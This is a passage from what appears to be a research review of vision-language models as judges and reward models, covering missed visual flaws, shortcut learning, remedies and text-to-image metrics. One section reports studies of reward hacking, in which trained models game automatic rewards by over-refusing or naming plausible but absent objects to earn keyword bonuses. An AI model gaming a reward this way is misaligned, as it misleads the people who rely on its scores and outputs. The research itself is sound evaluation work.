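| Pairwise, aspects | 11.6 / 17.7 | 15.7 / 24.4 | 14.5 / 23.6 | 13.7 / 25.9 |
| Pairwise, aspects and rules | 11.9 / 18.0 | 17.2 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 24.7 | 14.7 / 25.2 |
| Reference | 15.1 / 21.7 | 18.7 / 30.0 | 19.9 / 27.9 | 21.8 / 27.8 |

These judges are much stronger than the ones in the previous studies, but they still missed at least a third of the flaws when they scored answers one at a time without further guidance. For pictures, they missed about half. A general rubric didn't help with single answers, and it increased Claude Opus 4.6's miss rate by six percentage points. The judges did much better when they compared answers in pairs. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison, along with separate verdicts on each aspect.

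The results for harmless changes complicate this advice. A judge that notices flaws should change its score after a real flaw and leave it alone after a harmless edit. These are the percentages of answers whose score changed:

| Judge | Plain: real flaw | Plain: harmless change | Aspects: real flaw | Aspects: harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
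| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

Asking GPT-5.4 to score aspects separately seemed to help it catch 16 percentage points more flaws, but its scores then changed just as often after harmless edits. Part of the improvement is probably due to having several scores instead of one, which makes it more likely that at least one will change. The measure counts any change as a detection, even an increase. On this evidence, single scores barely distinguish a flawed answer from a harmlessly reworded one.

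In pairwise comparisons where two answers differed only in a harmless way, no judge rated them equally good more than 22.5% of the time. Some of the differences may have been slight losses of quality that a careful reader would notice. Even so, a pairwise judge seems better at picking the worse of two answers than at recognising that neither is worse. The formats also define a miss differently, so their miss rates aren't strictly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest miss rate in most pairwise tests, wrote the original answers and may have recognised its own style.

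When judges assessed answers one at a time, they had the most trouble with wrong objects, attributes or positions, and with errors of context, such as calling a kimono a sari. These errors leave the text fluent, so the judge has to look at the image to find them. Pairwise comparison helped a lot with these errors. In pictures, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest flaws to catch, and incoherent scenes, such as a half-finished room, were the easiest. When judges had a reference picture, they had particular trouble with errors in lettering.

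Khan and colleagues also checked whether judges notice flaws without lowering the score. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the Gemini judge's written justifications for any mention of an error. This turned up only a few more flaws, mostly in single scoring, so most missed flaws don't appear in the justification either. This result is compatible with that of Park and colleagues, who asked about the relevant detail directly, because a judge may be able to see a detail without considering it while grading.

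More reasoning did not reliably improve the judges. A larger reasoning budget helped when they scored answers one at a time, but a medium budget worked best for pictures, and the highest budget generally made the judges worse at pairwise comparison.

FOCUS doesn't include a run without images, so it can't show how many of the detected flaws the judges found by looking at the images. Some can be detected from the text alone, such as a bridge described as both open and closed.

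### When the image unsettles the judge

A judge could also use an image that it ought to ignore. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be figurative or literal. Thirteen VLMs classified the phrase's use on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. Each sentence came with no image, an image of the meaning it used, or an image of the other meaning. The models were told to decide from the sentence alone, so the label should have been the same in all three cases.

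Adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. The strongest judges changed fewer labels. GPT-5.2 changed 10.0% with the matching image and 9.1% with the misleading one, compared with 7.7% when the instruction was deleted. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small and older model, changed about 40% with either image.

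The changes didn't follow what the images showed. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences were towards the meaning shown in the misleading one. Agreement with the human labels was also nearly the same with no image (54.4%), the matching image (53.7%) and the misleading image (54.7%). These judges would have an image reliance score of almost exactly zero even though the image changed about a fifth of their verdicts, so a score near zero is poor evidence that a judge ignores the image.

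The content of an image probably does affect a judge's verdict, but in ways that have little to do with its meaning for the task. Omar and colleagues conclude that only the presence of an image matters, but their own data make this doubtful. Swapping one image for the other changed 17.1% of the labels, nearly as many as adding an image did. The models always gave their most probable label, so the swap should have changed very few labels if only the presence of an image mattered.

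Both images also showed something the phrase could mean, so we can't tell from the study what effect an unrelated or blank picture would have. In Zhang and colleagues' work on refusals, even a blank white image had a large effect on some models. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and nobody measured how often people change their labels when they see the same sentence twice. It is still fairly clear that including the image carries a risk when a criterion can be judged from text alone, such as whether an answer is polite.

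### What happens when a judge's scores train a model

Errors in a judge's benchmark scores mislead readers. When developers use the judge as a reward model, the model they train can learn the same errors.

Reward models can learn text shortcuts from their training data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three collections of human or automatic preferences between answers about images, and tested each model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new examples from the collection a model had trained on, but only 68.1% on the other two. Removing the images at test time lowered the 91.4% figure by just 2.8 points. A model trained and tested without images came within 1.2 points of the version that had them.

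The most extreme case was a collection called POVID, whose makers produced bad answers by inserting invented details, often irrelevant to the question, into good ones. A reward model could therefore learn that irrelevant description marks a bad answer, without checking whether the description was true. It scored 100% on POVID with images and 99.5% when trained and tested without them. The version with images scored 47.8% on one of the other collections, slightly worse than chance. Length was only a small part of the problem, since text-only models remained nearly as accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths of good and bad answers.

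To measure how much shortcuts reduce accuracy, Li and colleagues paired each reward model with a counterpart trained only on text. On unfamiliar test data, the full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on examples the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of that gap must come from examples that are hard for any model. Giving more weight in training to examples the text-only model got wrong raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%, which is better evidence that shortcuts are to blame.

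A model that trains against such a reward may learn to exploit it. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language and bypassing vision as a primary form of it in multimodal models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, produced it deliberately. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using three automatic rewards:

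- The outcome-only reward scores the form of the output and strongly favours refusal.
- The answer-aware reward also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds a keyword check for visual details and a penalty for hallucinations.

A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then examined the results and decided which outputs were reward hacking. These are the percentages on clear-cut questions:

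| Reward | 2B model | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

On ambiguous questions, the rate for the smallest model with the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%. Larger models hacked less, but the 32B model trained on the outcome-only reward still gave a worse answer than before this training in 54.9% of cases. With the answer-aware reward, its answers improved slightly on average but were still worse in 26.4% of cases.

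Yao and colleagues also define a newly rewarded failure rate, the hacking rate among outputs that earned more reward than the model's earlier answer to the same question. In several settings this was higher than the overall hacking rate, and they conclude that training created new failures. The measure shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad outputs, but it doesn't fully establish that the failures were new, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also a failure. The direct comparison with earlier answers is stronger evidence that training did harm.

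The table's last row is the most relevant to judges. Adding a check for visual evidence increased hacking at all four model sizes, though only by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A keyword check doesn't verify that a detail is in the image, so a model can earn the bonus by mentioning plausible objects.

When a VLM judge checked the visual evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more reliable check. However, they used the VLM judge on chart questions and the keyword check on safety questions, so the tasks differed as well as the checks. They also used the same VLM to reward the chart answers during training and to grade them afterwards. A model trained this way would be expected to get better grades from that VLM, whether or not a person checking the charts would find fewer invented details.

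## How can a judge be made to check the image?

Asking a judge to be careful does little good. Khan and colleagues gave judges a general rubric, but it didn't help them find planted flaws in single answers. More successful methods change what the judge must do before giving a verdict, how developers train it, or which tools it can use.

### Correcting the answers first

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, which found that judges favour the fuller of two answers even when it is wrong, also proposes a remedy called BIRCH. The judge receives the usual question, image and pair of answers, then works in three steps:

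1. It rewrites each answer to agree with the image. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor should contain a true version of every detail in either answer, so a fuller answer gets credit for what it gets right but not for what it invents. These are GPT-4o's accuracies on the benchmark by Chen and colleagues:

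| Method | All pairs | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the sparser answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points and lowered informativeness bias by up to 17 points. With BIRCH, five of the judges are more accurate on this benchmark than a rule of always picking the fuller answer. But GPT-4o is still right less than half the time when the fuller answer is the wrong one.

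When GPT-4o wrote an ordinary caption before judging, its accuracy fell slightly, to 65.8%, so putting the image into words doesn't by itself explain the gain. A caption written without regard to the answers can easily leave out the detail on which they differ.

The anchor is also a text proxy, so it can contain the judge's visual errors. If the judge misreads a detail while correcting the answers, the anchor will count against the answer that had it right. This is probably why judges with weak vision gained less. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by only 3.3 points on the benchmark in the table. GPT-5 also rated LLaVA's anchors less correct on average (3.74) than Gemini 2.5 Flash's (4.38), though both scored higher than the original answers (3.10 and 3.21). GPT-5 may favor fuller answers, so these ratings are weak evidence that the anchors are accurate.

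### A verification chain, worked through

BIRCH starts from the answers, which could lead the judge to see what they describe even if it isn't in the image. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) have the judge describe the images before it examines the answers' claims. They reason that a model pays less attention to an image as its own output gets longer, so it should look at the image early.

Take the photograph of a woman on a bench with a large black dog and an umbrella leaning against the bench. Answer A is "a woman sits on a bench with a small white dog, and an umbrella leans against the bench". Answer B is "a woman sits on a bench with a dog". The chain would run like this:

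1. **Observations.** The judge writes that a woman is sitting on a bench, a large black dog is beside her, and an umbrella leans against the bench.
2. **Claims.** It splits A into three claims (the woman on the bench, the small white dog, the umbrella) and B into two (the woman on the bench, a dog).
3. **Verification.** It checks each claim against the observations. A's claims about the woman and the umbrella pass, but the one about the dog fails. Both of B's claims pass.
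4. **Evaluation.** It compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. B is more accurate, but A mentions more.
5. **Scores.** It gives each answer a different whole number from 1 to 10, perhaps 5 for A and 7 for B.

The chain doesn't force the judge to base its scores on the checks. The judge could decide that the umbrella makes up for the dog and prefer A. An evaluator could instead reject any answer with a failed claim, but this would penalize long answers. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten true claims has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing every check.

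The verification step also compares text with text. If the judge's observations omit the umbrella, it may reject a true claim, and if they include a small white dog, all three of A's claims pass. BIRCH would at least check the umbrella, because A mentions it. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by asking the judge a direct question about the image for any claim that its observations don't settle.

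Kumar and colleagues first tried the chain on an open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without further training, using 500 pairs of each kind. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited pictures and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. The gain on reasoning is eight or nine pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

They then trained the judge on about 70,000 examples, with a reward of up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for preferring the right answer and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two answers, swapped the labels in the judge's notes to match, deleted its evaluation and scores, and had it write those parts again. The judge earned the consistency reward if it preferred the same answer after the swap. Before they added this reward, the judge chose the answer labelled A about twice as often as B, and afterwards it chose them nearly equally often.

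This tests position bias well, but it is weak evidence that the judge looked at the images. The judge keeps its old observations after the swap, so it can earn the point even if it invented them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such "consistency theater", although they think it would be difficult. As evidence that consistency depends on the images, they report that the untrained model was most consistent when given the right images, less so when given a grey square, and least when given images from other examples. Its accuracy fell close to chance with both replacements. The same test on the trained judge would be more informative.

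The trained judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating pictures, editing them, mixing text with pictures, and visual reasoning. The untrained model scored 58.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3%. The lead over Gemini is only about 30 pairs in 4,000, and Gemini was ahead on the last two tasks, but the score is still impressive for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. How much the chain contributed is less clear, because the study doesn't include a model trained on the same data without it. The small gains before training suggest that training mattered more.

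### Training on answers with visual errors

Park and colleagues, who showed that judges often overlook errors they can see, built training data to correct this. They keep each image unchanged and alter the text so that it conflicts with the image. For each correct answer, a model writes one version with only a visual error and one that also has faulty reasoning, the same two kinds used in their tests of judges. An automatic check discards versions in which the intended change didn't take effect.

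During training, the judge ranks all three answers. The correct answer should come first, then the one with only a visual error, then the one with both errors. The reward is 1 for the right order, two thirds if one neighbouring pair is swapped, zero for the exact reverse, and one third for any other order. Ranking a fluent answer with a visual error above the correct one therefore lowers the reward, but swapping the two wrong answers lowers it just as much, even though that mistake matters far less.

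After training on about 3,000 examples, Flex-Judge-VL-7B ranked a correct answer above one with a visual error in 85.7% of comparisons, up from 76.6%. Mistakes about details it also got wrong when asked about them directly fell from 9.4% to 6.7% of comparisons. Mistakes about details it got right when asked fell more, from 14.1% to 7.6%, so the training seems to have mainly helped the judge use visual details it could already identify.

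The benefit for ordinary answers was much smaller. Agreement with human choices, leaving out ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. A separate comparison suggests that the planted errors contributed little even to this smaller gain. The correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.404 before training, 0.454 after training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, 0.458 with planted errors, and 0.476 with planted errors and the ranking reward. The judge may have partly learned to recognise how a model writes a planted error. Testing it without the images would help to settle this, as it did for the reward models trained on POVID.

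Trained judges can also benefit from test questions they have already seen. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench also appear in RLAIF-V, a training set. Models trained on that set scored 80% on the shared pairs, compared with 60–64% for models that had never seen them, but had no lead on the rest. (Kumar and colleagues used RLAIF-V too, but tested on a different benchmark.)

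### Giving the judge a closer look

None of these methods shows the judge anything that wasn't in its first view of the image. That view can be poor, because a VLM turns each image into a limited number of tokens and large images have to shrink to fit. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure how many tokens an object spans on each side:

S = *m* × *s* ÷ *t*

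Here *m* is the object's size in pixels in the original image, *s* is the scale at which the model receives the image, and *t* is the width of a token in pixels.

Suppose the street sign photograph is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the digit is 40 pixels across, and the model accepts 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. Those tokens cover only 2.56 million of the photograph's 12 million pixels, so *s* is √(2.56 ÷ 12), or 0.46. The digit spans 40 × 0.46 ÷ 32 = 0.58 tokens. A crop of 1,000 by 750 pixels around the sign fits without shrinking, so the digit spans 1.25 tokens. Shi and colleagues recommend at least 1.5 tokens, so the crop needs to be enlarged slightly. Enlarging the shrunken photograph instead would not restore the lost detail.

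They tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, on finding small objects. In five of ten settings, splitting images by their rule significantly increased the share of objects found, in the best case from 62% to 90%. Splits that made objects smaller than in the whole image lowered that share in 19 of 21 settings. Judging answers is a different task, but a judge also has to be able to make out a digit in an image to check it.

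Some judges choose for themselves what to examine more closely. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this kind of judge as one that reaches its verdict through explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or verifying a particular point. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop and zoom, fetch pages from long documents, and run 19 text checks such as word counts. In one example, two answers give different zip codes for the address where a complaint form should be sent. The trained judge searched the document and found the right code on page 5, while the untrained model chose the wrong answer and claimed that the code in that answer was clearly visible.

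The table compares the models with tools off and on. ARMBench-VL tests judging, and V\* tests finding details in large images.

| | ARMBench-VL, tools off | Tools on | V\*, tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.1% | 44.3% | 75.4% | 50.3% |
| Trained judge | 59.2% | 64.6% | 82.2% | 86.4% |

Tools made the untrained model worse, drastically so on V\*. The trained judge's advantage on ARMBench-VL was 18.5 points with tools and 13.1 without them, so the tools added 5.4 points. Some of that 5.4 probably comes from the text checks, since part of the benchmark covers following instructions such as a word limit.

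A judge that calls a tool may still ignore the result. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes this failure as common in models with visual tools and attributes it to training rewards that encourage tool calls whether or not they help. Ding and colleagues found that a fixed bonus for using a tool produced more calls but lower accuracy than a reward that also depended on whether the answer was correct. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open models use tools even when they could answer directly.

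Other systems inspect different kinds of material in different ways. *VR-Thinker* presents a video judge that fetches frames as it reasons, and *ToolSciVer* (2026) uses different tools for tables, charts and other figures when checking scientific claims. A reading tool could help with text inside pictures. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's scores for generated pictures correlated strongly with human labels overall (0.87), but agreement was weaker where correct lettering mattered most.

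### Object detectors and assistance for blind users

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge assistance for blind and low-vision people, who often can't check an answer for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted 12 kinds of failure in correct answers about video clips, such as leaving out a seating area or falsely calling a path safe. The judge has two guesses to name the kind of failure, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 24.6%.

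Their remedy, VIA-Judge-Agent, fixes the order of the checks:

1. The judge reads the answer without the clip and looks for failures of form, such as redundancy.
2. Separate programs detect and outline objects, estimate their depth and position, and track them over time.
3. The judge uses this evidence to check what the answer describes, how it reasons and what it advises, and attaches a confidence to each verdict.
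4. The system returns the two failures with the highest confidence.

On a fifth of the benchmark, this raised accuracy on single failures by 2.4 to 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.2 to 6.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the source of the clips. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples had barely changed Qwen's accuracy. In a smaller test with Qwen, the full procedure scored 29.8%, the ordered checks without the programs 25.9%, and the programs without the ordered checks 21.1%. The last score is below Qwen's usual score of about 25%, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that tools can make a judge worse if it has no good way of using them.

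Zhao and colleagues also had models rewrite answers using the judges' feedback. Two blind or low-vision people compared 40 pairs of rewritten answers. They preferred the answer based on VIA-Judge-Agent's feedback 67.5% of the time, and the one based on the ordinary judge's feedback 17.5% of the time. They rated how clear, useful and safe the answers seemed but didn't verify what the clips showed, so they could have liked a confident but wrong answer just as much.

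### Blind spots, shared errors and cost

BIRCH and the verification chain can't correct a detail that the judge misreads every time. Training reduced such errors in Park and colleagues' test, but they remained in 6.7% of pairs. Cropping helps when the original file contains the detail and the judge knows where to look. If a leaf hides the digit, no tool will recover it, and the judge should conclude that the image doesn't support "147". BIRCH lets the judge write that something can't be confirmed. Kumar and colleagues' chain only classifies a claim as consistent with the observations or not, which makes it hard to tell a false claim from one that nobody could check.

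A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. Suppose each misreads 10% of details. If their errors are independent, both misread the same detail 1% of the time, but if they always misread the same details, this rises to 10% and the judge approves every error. Judges also tend to favour answers like their own. GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, although some of its answers may really have been better. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-4o's scores were compared with human scores, and it overrated GPT-5 the most and underrated the open models. Using another company's judge doesn't fully solve this, since Gemini 3 overrated every model. An object detector also makes errors, but they are less likely to be the same as a VLM's.

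The time per item varies widely. BIRCH needs one extra pass, which increased the time from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter judge. VIA-Judge-Agent took 64 to 124 seconds per clip instead of 13.5, so processing 10,000 clips one after another would take about 180 to 340 hours instead of 38. Park and colleagues' method adds no steps after training, and Kumar and colleagues' chain takes a single long pass. Evaluators can use the slow methods only for the items that need them. If they know roughly how large the relevant detail is, they can calculate S before calling any model and crop only the images in which the detail would be too small.

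## Do checks derived from the prompt show what is in a generated image?

Generated images rarely have a reference answer to be judged against, so the common automatic scoring methods derive a check from the prompt and run it on the image. Because the check uses the image itself, its result is much better evidence of what the image contains than the prompt alone, but it covers only what the prompt mentions.

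### How the main scores work

Suppose the prompt is "a woman holding two red apples".

CLIPScore, from 2021, relies on CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and texts into vectors and places a picture close to texts that describe it. If *u* is the picture's vector and *v* is the prompt's, the score is based on the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

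The result is a single number that doesn't show what is missing. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeGenBench* that the number can stay high when a picture swaps the colours of two objects, because every object and colour in the prompt is still there.

TIFA (2023) breaks the prompt into questions. A language model writes *N* questions with their expected answers, and a VLM answers them from the picture:

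TIFA = correct answers ÷ *N*

VQAScore (2024) asks a single question and uses the probability of the answer, so a hesitant "yes" counts for less than a confident one:

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | picture, "Does this image show a woman holding two red apples?")

*Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) found that VQAScore matched human ratings significantly better than CLIPScore did.

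*GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector instead of questions. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, counts, colours, positions, and colours of two different objects. The detector finds and outlines the objects, CLIP names their colours, and a formula works out their relative positions from the coordinates of their boxes. Each picture passes or fails. As *UniEvo-VL* (2026) sets out, the overall score is the plain average of the pass rates in the six categories:

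GenEval = (1/6) × Σ (pictures passed in category *c* ÷ pictures in category *c*)

GenEval can check for two apples or a red apple, but it can't check whether someone is holding an apple. Its position formula also fails in predictable ways. For example, it will probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much.

### The woman with three hands

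A checklist for the example prompt might ask five questions. Is there a woman? Are there apples? Are there exactly two? Are they red? Is the woman holding them? If the generator draws all of this correctly but gives the woman three hands, every answer is still "yes", so TIFA gives the picture 5 ÷ 5 = 1. VQAScore should also be close to 1, and the VLM's answer would be correct, since the picture does show a woman holding two red apples.

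A better VLM wouldn't change these scores, because none of the questions is about hands. The same goes for garbled lettering on the wall behind her, or a weapon on the table that nobody asked for. Human ratings can have this gap too. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people separately whether each generated picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, but used only the first answer, so a woman with three hands would count as correct.

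One remedy is to ask about things the prompt doesn't mention. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a VLM answer four fixed questions about every picture to detect unrequested visual styles. This works for faults that the evaluator expects. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) also draws questions from the picture itself. Its judge first writes questions from the prompt, including some about likely distortions. It then lists the objects in the picture and their relations, and asks whether each object has a plausible shape, texture and structure. It rates each question from 1 to 5, averages each set, and weights the two averages equally.

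This judge could notice the third hand, but the flaw might hardly affect the score. Pictures with up to five objects get about 14 questions of the second kind on average. If one of the 14 catches the hand and gets a 1, while every other question gets a 5, the total is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (13 × 5 + 1) ÷ 14 = 4.86 out of 5

Most people would judge the picture more harshly than that. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem because their visual quality score isn't an average. A VLM compares each picture with reference pictures that experts have sorted into levels from 0 to 5. If the picture's structure is worse than in the level 3 references, its grade can't exceed 2, however attractive the rest is. The VLM still has to detect the flaw in the hand, and the judges that Khan and colleagues tested missed about half of the planted flaws when they scored pictures one at a time without further guidance.

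### How far GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures when it came out. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements, including some on pictures made from expanded versions of the prompts. The table gives the results for the original prompts. Its last column shows the gap that a detector would produce if it misjudged 17% of correct pictures and 17% of incorrect ones.

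| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap (points) | Gap with constant 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 12.8 |
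| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 14.7 |

The gap grew from almost nothing to 17.7 points, while papers in this field often report gains of two or three points. The gap also changed the ranking. People rated Gemini 2.5 Flash Image best of the eight models, but it came third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to a change in the images generators produce. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one generated by Bagel for a bench.

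The last column suggests another reason for much of the growth. If people accept a share *h* of the pictures, a detector with a constant 17% error rate will accept

0.83*h* + 0.17(1 − *h*)

When about half of the pictures are right, the detector's wrong rejections and wrong passes nearly cancel. When almost all are right, few pictures can be wrongly passed, so nearly every error lowers the score. The gap would therefore have widened to about 15 points even if the detector had been as reliable on new pictures as on old ones. However, a constant error rate can't explain the change in ranking. Gemini's gap is 3 points larger than predicted and Bagel's is 4 points smaller, so the detector seems to be less accurate on some generators' pictures than on others'.

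A later check of GenEval's rejections fits this account. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 of them (83.7%) met the requirements. With 95% of pictures correct, about 80% of the constant-error detector's rejections would be mistaken. (The review covered only failed pictures and used a model instead of people, so it says nothing about pictures that GenEval wrongly passed.)

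Another of Kamath and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence of real drift. They ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen VLM, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from incorrect pictures well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. This measure of separation doesn't depend directly on how many pictures are correct, though it could still fall because newer generators make subtler mistakes. Either way, a judge that agreed with people last year needs checking again.

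### The replacement score

GenEval is also too easy now. With the expanded prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of pictures from each of the four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art. GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 parts that a picture can get right or wrong. "A woman holding two red apples" would have five parts: the woman, the holding, the number, the colour and the apples. In the human ratings, Qwen-Image did best with expanded prompts, getting 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of whole pictures. One wrong part makes the whole picture wrong, so if the parts failed independently, 85.3% accuracy on each would make about 38% of pictures fully correct.

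The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per part and records the probability *pᵢ* that the VLM gives to the right answer. It then combines the probabilities in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (*p₁* + … + *pₙ*) ÷ *n*

geometric mean = (*p₁* × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Suppose the picture shows three apples instead of two, and the VLM gives 0.10 for the number and 0.97 for each of the other four parts. The arithmetic mean is 0.80, about what TIFA would give. The geometric mean is 0.62, because a low value on any part pulls it down more.

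Kamath and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using AUROC, the probability that a correct picture scores higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The averages rank the eight generators in the same order as the human ratings, except for Flux.1-dev.

The level of the scores is much less accurate. On the original prompts, people found 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct, but its average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%. Part of the gap comes from the formula, since the picture with three apples is wrong but still counts as 0.62 in the average. A Soft-TIFA score of 44.6% therefore doesn't mean that 44.6% of the pictures match their prompts.

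### Single pictures and whole models

Automatic scores can agree closely with people about which generator is better but poorly about individual pictures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 pictures in eight categories. ImageReward is a model trained on people's preferences between pictures, and the Aesthetic Score rates a picture's appeal without the prompt. Some of the rank correlations for individual pictures are below.

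| Score | Colour | Position in 2D | Position in 3D | Number of objects | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

No score was best in every category. Question-based scores did well on colour but much worse on depth, and they often gave values close to 1, which makes it hard to tell a good picture from a better one. CLIPScore, which researchers still use widely, was not among the top two in any category. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and other old systems, so the exact figures may not hold for current generators.

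Marjit and colleagues report similar results on seven collections of pictures with public human ratings. Rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for CLIPScore and from 0.33 to 0.70 for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA managed 0.42 to 0.72 on the six collections where they tested it. Their own 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.49 to 0.80 and came first on five of the seven, which is impressive because it learned from a larger VLM's verdicts and not from human ratings. (The paper's headline claim covers 11 benchmarks, but it describes the other four as lacking human annotations, so they are weaker evidence of agreement with people.)

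*WeGenBench* reports both kinds of agreement for the same scores. For each of 2,000 prompts, experts compared two pictures from different generators, once for how well they matched the prompt and once for visual quality. The table shows how often the experts preferred the picture that scored better, excluding tied scores, and how closely each score's ranking of 16 generators matched the experts' ranking.

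| What the experts judged | Score | Picked the experts' winner | Rank correlation, 16 generators | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with prompt | VQAScore | 65% | 0.87 | 1.9 places |
| | Checklist | 66% | 0.87 | 1.8 places |
| | Overall review | 71% | 0.91 | 1.3 places |
| Visual quality | ImageReward | 52% | 0.05 | 5.3 places |
| | HPSv3 | 57% | 0.24 | 4.8 places |
| | Reference pictures | 61% | 0.83 | 2.1 places |

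The checklist disagreed with the experts about one pair in three but still ranked the generators well. Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose people prefer generator A's picture to B's on 60% of prompts, and a score agrees with them 66% of the time whichever generator they prefer. The score will then favour A on

0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 53.2% of prompts

Over 2,000 prompts, chance variation is only about 1.1 points, so A will almost certainly come out ahead. This holds only if the errors are unrelated to the generator. GenEval's errors on Gemini were related to the generator, so more prompts wouldn't have helped. A ranking that is off by nearly two places on average also can't show which of two neighbouring generators is better.

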